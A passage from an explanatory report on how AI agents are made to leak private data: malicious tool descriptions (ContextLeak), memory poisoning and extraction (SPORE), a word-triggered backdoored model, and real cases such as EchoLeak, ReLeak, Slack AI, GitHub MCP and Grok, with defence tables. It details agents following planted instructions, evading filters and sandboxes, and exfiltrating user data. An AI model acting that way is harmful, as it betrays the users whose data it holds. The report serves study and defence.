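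The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write these descriptions. They built 800 simulated users, each with three rounds of earlier conversation, three to five ordinary tools, and a request from one of ten fields, including email, finance, medicine and travel. They tested each candidate description by adding the hostile tool to one simulated user's list. The candidate scored 0 if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent used it, the candidate scored 1, plus up to 1 more for how closely the text passed to the tool matched the text the researchers wanted. Over 300 rounds of 512 candidates each, training made the model more likely to write the kinds of description that scored well. All of this ran on a single graphics processor, so a modestly funded attacker could do the same.

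They then tested the finished attack on 200 new simulated users. To see how much of a prompt or conversation the tool received, they calculated an edit distance score:

EDS(A, C) = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Here C is the true text, A is the text the agent passed to the tool, and |A| and |C| are their lengths in tokens. Lev(A, C) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a conversation is 200 tokens long and the agent passes on a copy that is exact except for 30 missing tokens. The distance is 30 and the score is 1 − 30/200, or 0.85.

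That is also ContextLeak's average for conversation history. The agent chose the hostile tool for 89 per cent of users when the target was the conversation and for 92 per cent when it was the user's current prompt. In the latter case it leaked a nearly perfect copy, with a score of 0.99. The tool list was harder to steal, as the agent chose the tool for 86 per cent of users but revealed on average only 65 per cent of the names of their other tools.

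These scores cover only the users for whom the agent chose the hostile tool. If the other 11 per cent count as zero, the average for conversations falls from 0.85 to about 0.76. ContextLeak improved on older attacks mainly in what the agent handed over. When the target was the conversation, ToolHijacker, a method for getting a tool chosen, succeeded for 83 per cent of users but scored only 0.54.

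The attacker does not need to know which model the victim uses. Jia and colleagues trained ContextLeak against agents running on Qwen-3-8B and then tried the same attack on six other models.

| Model running the agent | Tool chosen, target: prompt | Tool chosen, target: conversation | Tool chosen, target: tool list | Edit distance score, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 92% | 89% | 86% | 0.85 |
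| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 66% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 71% | 70% | 60% | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 77% | 70% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% | 0.91 |

The researchers suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow a tool's stated requirements more faithfully. The table gives this some support, since both GPT-5 models chose the tool at least as often as GPT-4.1. The attack also worked on unfamiliar users, whose requests came from a different dataset and different fields. When the target was the conversation, the agent chose the tool for 74 per cent of these users.

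The rate was much lower for a real product, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the hostile tool in 22 of 100 cases. Claude Code had 20 tools, compared with four to six for the simulated users, so the lower rate may be due as much to competition between tools as to the model. When Claude Code did choose the hostile tool, it gave away most of the conversation, with a score of 0.77.

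Programs that look for malicious tools did almost nothing to stop the attack. Jia and colleagues tested four of them on 200 hostile tool descriptions and 200 harmless ones. The programs missed at least 97 per cent of the hostile descriptions because the text contained no explicit instruction. One of the four, a scanner designed for MCP tools, missed all 200.

The researchers also tested models that other teams had trained to resist injected instructions. When the attack targeted the conversation, StruQ and SecAlign chose the hostile tool for only 6 per cent of users, compared with 67 per cent for the original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A third model, Meta-SecAlign, chose it for 68 per cent. Jia and colleagues attribute the low rates for StruQ and SecAlign to damage to the models' ability to use tools. But even without an attack, the original model picked the correct tool only 18 per cent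 of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether such training would protect a competent agent.

All these figures apply only to victims who have already installed the hostile tool. ContextLeak also tends to be the first and only tool the agent calls, so it usually misses what other tools would have returned. In Ruth's case, it would probably get her request about the landlord but not the bank statement.

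### Claude's memory and the July 2026 demonstration

Memory removes part of that limit, because a new conversation can draw on old ones. Paul describes two parts of the memory in Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. The software summarizes the user's recent conversations once a day in a few paragraphs, which it adds to every new chat. Claude can also search the full history of past chats with a tool. The summary immediately gives an attacker a short profile of the user, and the search tool can find the details.

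Anthropic tries to limit what enters this record. In a test described in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, the memory tool's instructions told Claude not to store passwords, social security numbers or credit card numbers. Such a rule keeps out data with an obvious format, but it would not stop Claude from storing a fact like Ruth's redundancy.

Researchers had already found ways to get chats out of Claude. In October 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. Underhill (2025), in *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, reports that the stolen data could include chat histories. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in and further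 instructions hidden from the user. Claude followed both when the user pressed Enter. The attack exposed conversation history and memory even if the user had connected no outside tools. According to VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions by the time of publication but was still working on the other flaws used in the attack.

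Paul, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a method that needed only Claude's ordinary web browsing. Claude's browsing tool is read-only, so it can request a page but cannot fill in a form or post a message. But a page's address can carry data out, just as an image's address can.

Anthropic had anticipated this and let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. When Paul asked Claude to visit an address containing his name, the tool blocked the request. But the rule about links let a website's owner decide which addresses Claude could open. Paul built a site where every page linked to a further page for each letter of the alphabet. Claude could then spell out a word one letter at a time by following links, and it spelled "ayush-paul" in ten page requests.

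The attack also needed a convincing pretext. An openly hostile page failed, as did several cover stories. Paul eventually built a coffee shop website with a fake security check, supposedly from the internet company Cloudflare, that asked AI assistants to identify their users by name. The site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would not see it. The server log recorded Paul's name, employer and home town, and nothing in the chat suggested that Claude had sent them.

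The channel was slow. Each request could carry only one of 26 letters or a hyphen, which is less than five bits, so copying out a month of conversation would take many thousands of requests. But an attacker with access to memory can have the assistant look up a few valuable facts, such as the answer to a security question, and send only those.

Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched, according to Willison (2026). It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself. The fix makes Claude a less capable browser, but it does not depend on the model recognising a trick. It closes one route for sending data out, but Claude still has private data in memory and is still exposed to hostile pages, the two conditions that made the theft worthwhile.

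### Planting instructions in memory

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can plant an instruction that takes effect later, when the user says something worth stealing. In an ordinary injection, the attacker gets whatever is in the context when the agent reads the planted text.

Piet and colleagues tested this with a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and when the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the email's instructions enter the assistant's memory. They have no effect until the user brings up finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents, perhaps weeks later. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. A program improved the attack emails by trying variations against the assistant, keeping the better ones and asking a language model why the others had failed. The researchers then tested the best emails on conversations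 the program had not used.

They compared four kinds of memory. The first kept past conversations in the context until it was full. The second split them into passages and retrieved the ones most similar to the user's latest message. The third was a plain list of facts that the assistant updated itself, and the fourth was Mem0, a popular memory package in which a separate model extracts facts from each exchange. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked in 80 to 100 per cent of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 per cent on GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70 per cent of tests with retrieved passages, but never with Mem0.

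These rates come from small samples, with five topics and four test conversations for each. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. The order of the harmless sessions affected the results too. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the assistant that kept whole conversations, the attack worked in every test for 14 of the orders but much less often for the other six.

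Piet and colleagues measured how much their memory defences reduced the assistant's performance on seven types of ordinary task, such as recalling a fact or answering an email. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with memory that retrieves passages.

| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Remember only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier answers |
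| Save nothing from a session in which the assistant opened the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything learned from email |
| Store memories in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single type of task |
| Block sending once outside content has entered the session | 0% | 71% | Reading email and then replying |

Only the last defence comes with a guarantee. The software marks everything that comes from the inbox, including memories saved afterwards, and blocks anything from being sent in a session that has used marked text. No wording can get round this, because the software applies the rule regardless of the model's output. But Ruth asked her assistant to read an email and answer it, which the rule forbids. An assistant that remembered only what the user typed would suit her better, although it would forget its own advice.

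The model itself may offer some resistance. Rehberger tried to plant false memories in Claude Opus 4.7 and succeeded in five of ten attempts. In all ten, including the five that succeeded, Opus either detected a possible injection or expressed doubt about saving the information.

### Extracting memories through a tool

Services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep each user's memory separate, so one user cannot ask for another's. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, show how a malicious tool gets round this separation. Agents often include remembered facts in their requests to tools, such as a health condition when booking a doctor's appointment. Many memory systems also fetch the memories most similar to the latest text the agent received. If that text came from a tool, the tool's owner can influence which memories the system fetches.

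Their attack, SPORE, separates the instruction to send memories from the topics used to search for them. The tool's first answer contains an instruction to keep calling the tool and passing on what the agent has retrieved. This instruction stays in the recent conversation, so each later answer contains only a topic. If the instruction came with every topic, its wording would pull each search towards the same few memories. The attacker also tracks which parts of the memory have been searched. The memory system compares texts with an embedding model and returns the few records nearest to each topic. The attacker can therefore assume that any unseen record is at least as far from the topic as the furthest record returned, and choose the next topic to search beyond that distance.

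The researchers filled an agent's memory with 200 records of medical consultations. Over 200 user requests that called the hostile tool, SPORE extracted 80.0 per cent of the records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best earlier method, adapted to work through a tool. With 20 such requests, SPORE extracted 47.0 per cent, because its instructions stayed in the conversation and so the extraction resumed when the user asked about something else.

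In the hardest test, the user called the tool once and then opened a new session. SPORE had saved an instruction in long-term memory, and over the next 200 questions SPORE extracted 76.5 per cent of the records. Those questions resembled the planted memory, so the software was likely to retrieve it. When the questions had little in common with the planted memory, SPORE extracted 42.0 per cent.

Gao and colleagues also attacked agents they had set up on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. They extracted between 29.5 and 67.5 per cent of the test records, depending on the platform and how often the user called the tool. The operator of a hostile tool may also learn whose memories it has collected, because users often sign in through an access token that can include their identity.

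Many users would notice that something was wrong during the attack. In the test that extracted 80.0 per cent, they got a proper answer to only 61.5 per cent of requests. Using a second model to remove suspicious instructions from the tool's answers reduced the share stolen to 54.0 per cent, and a warning in the system prompt reduced it to 32.5 per cent. Gao and colleagues recommend that platforms restrict each tool to the memories it needs, so that a weather service, for example, would have no access to medical records even if it manipulated the agent's behaviour.

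Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tamper with the model itself, whereas in all the attacks so far an outsider deceives an unaltered one. They retrained three freely downloadable models so that ordinary words from a particular field, such as the names of two streaming programs in the same question, trigger a leak. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like a web search. This happened in at least 94 per cent of questions that contained the chosen words. When the trigger was two or more words, it happened in no more than 0.3 per cent of unrelated questions. The models' scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1 per cent, so someone who downloaded one would have little reason to suspect it.

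### Grok, August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a way to steal conversations from Grok that hides the attacker's instructions from filters, which usually scan incoming text for suspicious wording. Its *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. A filter does not decrypt the instructions, so it finds only meaningless characters. When a user asks for a summary of the page, Grok writes and runs a program that decrypts them. The instructions then arrive as the output of Grok's own program, which Adversa believes the model trusts more than text from a web page. They tell Grok to put the user's data into a web address and open it.

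The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that the demonstration sent the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed in that one conversation. The phrase "leaks chat histories" in the company's headline could suggest that the attack exposed every past chat. The leak is serious, but much smaller than the months of history that a memory search could reach.

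Adversa sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result. It also withheld the working attack text, which makes its claim harder to check. Adversa says it told xAI about the attack in June and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) repeats an Ars Technica report that Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* also reports this. These reports are weak confirmation because the journalists may have relied on Adversa's own test. A statement from xAI or a replication by an independent team would settle the matter.

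The details are at least plausible, because they fit the earlier cases. Rony Utevsky, who developed the attack, told The Register that the theft does not work on Google's Gemini, because programs that Gemini runs cannot reach outside websites to send them the conversation. Gemini can still decrypt the hidden text, and Adversa used this to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give. Adversa advises developers to restrict what an agent can do with anything derived from a fetched or decrypted page, rather than rely on recognising the hostile text.

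### Conversations taken without prompt injection

The largest known exposures of real conversations came from databases that companies left open, not from deceiving a model. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. A year later 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database at Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app, had let a researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, some of whom had asked about suicide. No agent experiment has involved nearly as many real people, though the researcher's access does not prove that criminals had already copied the messages.

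Browser extensions can copy a conversation from the page as the user reads it. In December 2025 Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about six million users, was collecting their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The collection was on by default and continued when the VPN was off. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, bringing the total to more than eight million users. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection and said the company shared data for marketing analysis. Unlike the Grok demonstration, this was systematic collection from real users, and making the models more resistant to injection would not have prevented it.

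Chatbots send their answers in small pieces as they write them. Encryption hides the text of each piece in transit, but an observer can still see its size and timing. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that these patterns can reveal a chat's topic. They recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained software to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones.

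A real eavesdropper would have to contend with many false alarms, because few people ask about any given topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce about 100 false alarms for each true case. The researchers estimated that, at that ratio, they could set the detector strictly enough for many of the models that every conversation it flagged was a true case, and it would still find 5 to 20 per cent of the true cases. An internet provider or a government could use this to identify people who ask about a forbidden subject without reading their chats. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text to each piece of a reply they send, which disguises its size.

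## Retrieved documents and tool results, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent fetches most of the private text in its context from a mailbox, a document store or a customer database, usually without showing it to anyone. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly extracted such text from commercial products, mostly by getting the agent to fetch an attacker's text along with the private data.

### How a search copies documents into the context

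A model cannot read a company's whole archive for every question. Many agents therefore search the archive first and read only the best matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The software cuts each document into passages in advance. Suppose a letting agency's handbook is 12,000 tokens long, and the software cuts it into passages of 400 tokens, each overlapping the previous one by 50 so that fewer sentences are cut off. Each passage starts 350 tokens after the start of the previous one, so the handbook becomes 35 passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the software stores with the text.

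When someone asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers too. The software compares it with each passage, often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for how large the numbers in each list are overall. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with only two, a question about notice periods might be (0.8, 0.6), the clause on notice (0.6, 0.8) and the clause on pets (0, 1). The notice clause scores 0.96 and the pets clause 0.6.

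The software then copies the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, into the context beside the question. Together they add 2,000 tokens of the handbook, although one sentence would have answered the question.

The score measures only how close two texts are in meaning, regardless of who wrote them. An outsider who can add text to the store and guess what people will ask can therefore write a passage that ranks highly. Company systems usually limit each search to documents the user is allowed to open. This keeps out a colleague's salary letter, but not an email that an attacker sent to the user.

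### One field needed, twenty returned

Agents also get data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Suppose Omar, who works at the agency that manages Ruth's flat, asks the agency's assistant when her tenancy ends. The model calls a tenancy lookup tool, and the database returns this invented record.

```
{
  "tenancy_id": "T-20418",
  "tenant_name": "Ruth Hale",
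  "date_of_birth": "1991-06-14",
  "phone": "07700 900418",
  "email": "ruth@example.com",
  "previous_address": "8 Mill Row",
  "employer_at_application": "Harlow Print Ltd",
  "annual_income": 34500,
  "credit_check": "pass, one missed payment",
  "guarantor_name": "Anna Hale",
  "guarantor_phone": "07700 900562",
  "bank_account_ending": "3317",
  "monthly_rent": 1150,
  "deposit": 1325,
  "start_date": "2025-03-01",
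  "end_date": "2027-02-28",
  "late_payments": 1,
  "key_safe_code": "4071",
  "last_message_from_tenant": "Boiler is losing pressure again",
  "staff_note": "Landlord would settle for 1200"
}
```

Omar needs one field, the end date. An ordinary program would read that field and ignore the other nineteen. An agent's software typically adds the whole record to the context and sends it to the model again at every later step. Omar sees only the date, but the context holds enough information to impersonate Ruth, as well as her guarantor's phone number and the code to her keys. It also holds a line that Ruth would want to read, because the landlord is asking her for £1,240.

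Returning whole records is useful because Omar's next question may be about the deposit. But developers can instead have a tool return only the fields a request needs, and some APIs let the caller specify those fields. If Omar then asks about the deposit, the agent has to make another call, which takes a little more time.

A record can contain an attacker's text as well as private data. In this one, the tenant wrote the boiler message, and a different tenant could have written instructions there. The security company Reco tested this with a customer-records agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Reco planted a fake internal routing note in a sales lead's record. Although the system prompt contained explicit instructions to treat record fields as passive data and flag any instructions in them, the model followed the note and looked up a different company's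 deals, telling the user that this was to avoid a clash with an existing deal. The query brought unrelated business data into the context but sent nothing out, so the theft was incomplete. This is also a single case from a company that sells security products, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable would do this.

### Extracting documents by asking for them

The first measurements concerned attackers who could query a retrieval system directly. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote two-part queries. One part resembled the material the attacker wanted, so that the search would fetch it, and the other told the model to repeat the text it had received. They extracted private passages from a store of doctor-patient conversations and a collection of company emails.

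Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, extracted stored text from all 25 custom GPTs they attacked, using at most two queries each. With 100 queries, they recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book and 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection. The share was smaller for the collection because it held far more text. They took about 47,000 words from it, compared with about 32,000 from the book.

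*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates these quantities, scoring how much of the store an attacker's queries lead the search to fetch and how much of the fetched text the model then reproduces. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The benchmark also reports an attack success rate, the share of queries that extract any stored information. An attacker whose 100 queries all return the same five passages has a success rate of 100 per cent but has obtained only those five passages. SPORE, the attack on agent memory, avoided this repetition by steering each search towards records it had not yet reached.

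An outsider cannot query a company's internal assistant, so in the best-known cases the attacker planted text where the assistant would find it and waited for an employee to ask a question.

### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack is a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. Its assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching the messages the user could read. These included messages in private channels, direct messages and messages in all of the company's public channels, even those the user had never joined.

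In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed how someone with an ordinary account in a Slack workspace could steal data from other people's private messages. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel they had created. When a colleague later asked Slack AI for something stored in a private channel (an access key, in the demonstration), the search returned both the private message and the attacker's instruction. Slack AI followed the instruction and displayed what looked like a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server. PromptArmor noted that Slack AI's answer did not cite the attacker's message as a source, so the victim had little chance of tracing the attack.

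Slack had also just begun to let the assistant read uploaded files. PromptArmor warned that an outsider might no longer need an account, because an employee could upload a document with hidden instructions.

Slack first replied that members could search public channels by design and that it saw insufficient evidence of a flaw. The demonstration did use a public message that anyone in the workspace could read, but the message it took was private. After PromptArmor published its findings, Salesforce said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

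### GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

The next case, which required no click, involved GitHub's MCP server. GitHub stores code in repositories, some public and some private, and the server gives an agent access to both kinds through the user's account. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, in a public repository.

Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, set up a user with a public repository for a small game and several private repositories. It filed an issue in the public repository asking for more information about the author. The user then asked an agent, Claude Desktop running on Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The proposed change included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan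 to move to South America.

Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve each tool call. Invariant pointed out that many people turn this off, since an agent may make dozens of calls in a task and nearly all of them are harmless.

Invariant said GitHub could not fix the weakness by patching the server, because every component had worked as its makers intended. It advised users to let an agent open only one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional "lockdown mode" to the server, which hides text in public repositories unless the person who wrote it can change the code there. This keeps strangers' instructions away from the model, but it also hides their bug reports, which are one of the main things a maintainer would want an agent to read.

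### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, files, chats and calendar. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, developed an attack on Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The attacker sent the victim one email, and the victim didn't open it or click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot's search could bring the email into the context along with confidential material.

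To make this likely, Aim Labs used the way retrieval splits documents into passages. Each passage of a long email can cover a different subject, such as holiday policy or onboarding new staff, and each subject gives the attacker another chance to match a question the victim may ask.

The email also had to get past several of Microsoft's defences. A filter checked for prompt injections, and Aim Labs avoided it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient. A second defence removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative format. A third allowed the browser to load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web pages on request, so the data could travel through Microsoft's own systems to the attacker.

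Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers before Aim Labs published the details in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

### ReLeak, December 2026

The same researchers went back to Copilot in 2026, after Cato Networks had bought their company. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new attack chains that start with an email and end in data theft. It is probably the most telling case of the year, because Microsoft had known about this kind of attack on Copilot for well over a year.

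All three chains begin as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email and an ordinary question to Copilot. Faisal (2026) describes how each one sent the data out in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In the first, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing sent that information to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. In the second, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with confidential data in a link, and the data left when Microsoft's software processed the file in the background. In the third, Copilot ran a program that sent the data out directly. Microsoft runs such programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got round the restriction.

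Microsoft's injection filters did not stop any of the three chains. The first also repeats part of EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. In both, a rule that treated Microsoft's own services as trusted gave little protection because one of those services would contact an outside server on request.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. It took at most 50 days to fix the sandbox flaw, which it rated critical, and at least 87 to fix the image flaw. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers have nothing to install. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming findings,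 but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws existed.

Reports in 2026 described other flaws in Copilot besides ReLeak, as well as flaws in other companies' agents. In June, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, described a theft that took one click. That same week, Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported that a Copilot flaw had exposed company files and login codes. Security researchers had found that flaw, although the headline refers to attackers. In September, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, covered SalesBleed, in which injected instructions extracted customer records from Salesforce's agents through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Stolen text can be sent out as part of the name being looked up. PromptArmor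 reported in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that it had also found a way to extract data from Rovo, the agent of the software company Atlassian. The attacker's logs contained work tickets and internal documents, and the attack bypassed the setting that companies use to restrict Rovo's web searches.

### Why the permission checks did not help

In all four main cases, the agent read with its user's permissions, so it could open both the attacker's message and the user's private channel, repository or mailbox. The attacker did not break a password or gain the right to open a private file. The access rules checked and allowed each read separately, but no rule covered the model acting on both texts once they were in the same context.

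Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone with less authority gets it to use its authority on their behalf. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents and adds that their confusion is unusual. An agent may correctly identify whom it works for and still misjudge what that person wanted, because the request and the planted instruction both arrive as text.

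Stricter file permissions would reduce what a successful attack can take. If Omar cannot open another branch's records, an attacker cannot steal them by sending him an email. But stricter permissions would not protect anything Omar needs for his own work.

Vendors mostly responded by blocking the routes by which data could leave, but useful products keep gaining new ones. Faisal notes that Copilot's abilities to show images, write files and run code each became such a route. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made." In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents within ten days. Their targets included Claude's browser extension and an agent's memory, and Constantin traced all four attacks to one underlying flaw.

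### Silent Egress: counting what leaves the network

In a small laboratory experiment, Lan and colleagues at eBay recorded network traffic to measure how often such an attack succeeds. Most earlier tests had judged an attack by the agent's answer, but an agent can give a harmless answer even after sending a secret to a stranger.

The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, freely downloadable model, and placed a secret in its context. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. Like many assistants, the agent fetched a preview of any link in the conversation, including the page's title and a description that people reading the page never see. The researchers put their instruction in the title, the hidden description, the body of the page or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The instruction told it either to send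 the secret in one request or to split it into four pieces and send them separately. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The researchers' server received data in 423 of the 480 runs with planted text, or 88.1 per cent. It received nothing in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the leaks. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer looked normal, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed them.

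When the agent sent the whole secret in one request, the attack worked in 238 of 240 runs, and the location of the instruction made little difference. Splitting the secret across several requests worked in 185 of 240 runs, because the small model had to keep track of the pieces.

Lan and colleagues also report that splitting the secret reduced the share of runs with leakage visible in the first request from 96.7 to 26.3 per cent, a 73 per cent cut. This figure is hard to trust. They define the measure as the share of runs in which any fragment of the secret appears within the first n requests, so it cannot fall as n grows. Yet they report 26.3 per cent for the first request and 15.8 per cent for the first three. The general idea is sound, since four characters of a key look harmless on their own, but the 73 per cent figure may not measure what the definition describes.

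They then tested defences with the instruction in the body of the page, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt says never to follow instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Software allows requests only to listed sites | 100% | 0% |
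| Software blocks suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Software blocks addresses containing words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Software blocks random-looking text in addresses | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed sites gives the clearest result, because the agent tried to send the secret every time and the software blocked each attempt. In practice a list offers less protection, because an approved site may pass requests on to other sites, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot.

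The last three rows are less convincing. The rule for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which was in the researchers' own collection address. An attacker could use another word. The two filters on outgoing text act after the model has written the request, so they should not change how often the model tries to send it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such a filter is running, but they do not explain how information about the filter could have reached the model.

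The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal, and the model was small and had no special training against injection. The 88 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial agent. Lan and colleagues argue that better models might do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully, but Anthropic's published results for its own models suggest the opposite.

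### Current success rates

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The table gives the rates that journalists and analysts have taken from them, with an older model for comparison. An "attempt" is one try at getting an injection past the model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
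| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browsing, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

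The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The success rate of injection attacks depends as much on the setting as on the model, so a single rate for a model leaves out most of the information. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. On LivePI, a separate benchmark, its rate was 10.7 per cent, the lowest of the five models listed in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* in May 2026. The others were Kimi K2.5 at 16.6 per cent, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2, GLM-5 at 27.8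 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6.

For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk these rates imply depends heavily on whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of attempts succeed, independently of one another, at least one of the 200 attempts would succeed in 56 per cent of scenarios.

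Progress has continued since Opus 5. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic announced the next versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table does not cover its newest models.

The zero for browsing is impressive, but a test of 129 scenarios cannot show that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3 per cent of all comparable scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no success about one time in twenty. The Decoder also reports that the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. Another company's agent built on the same model may not have the same protections.

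### An agent that reads thousands of pages

If every hostile page has the same chance p of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n hostile pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

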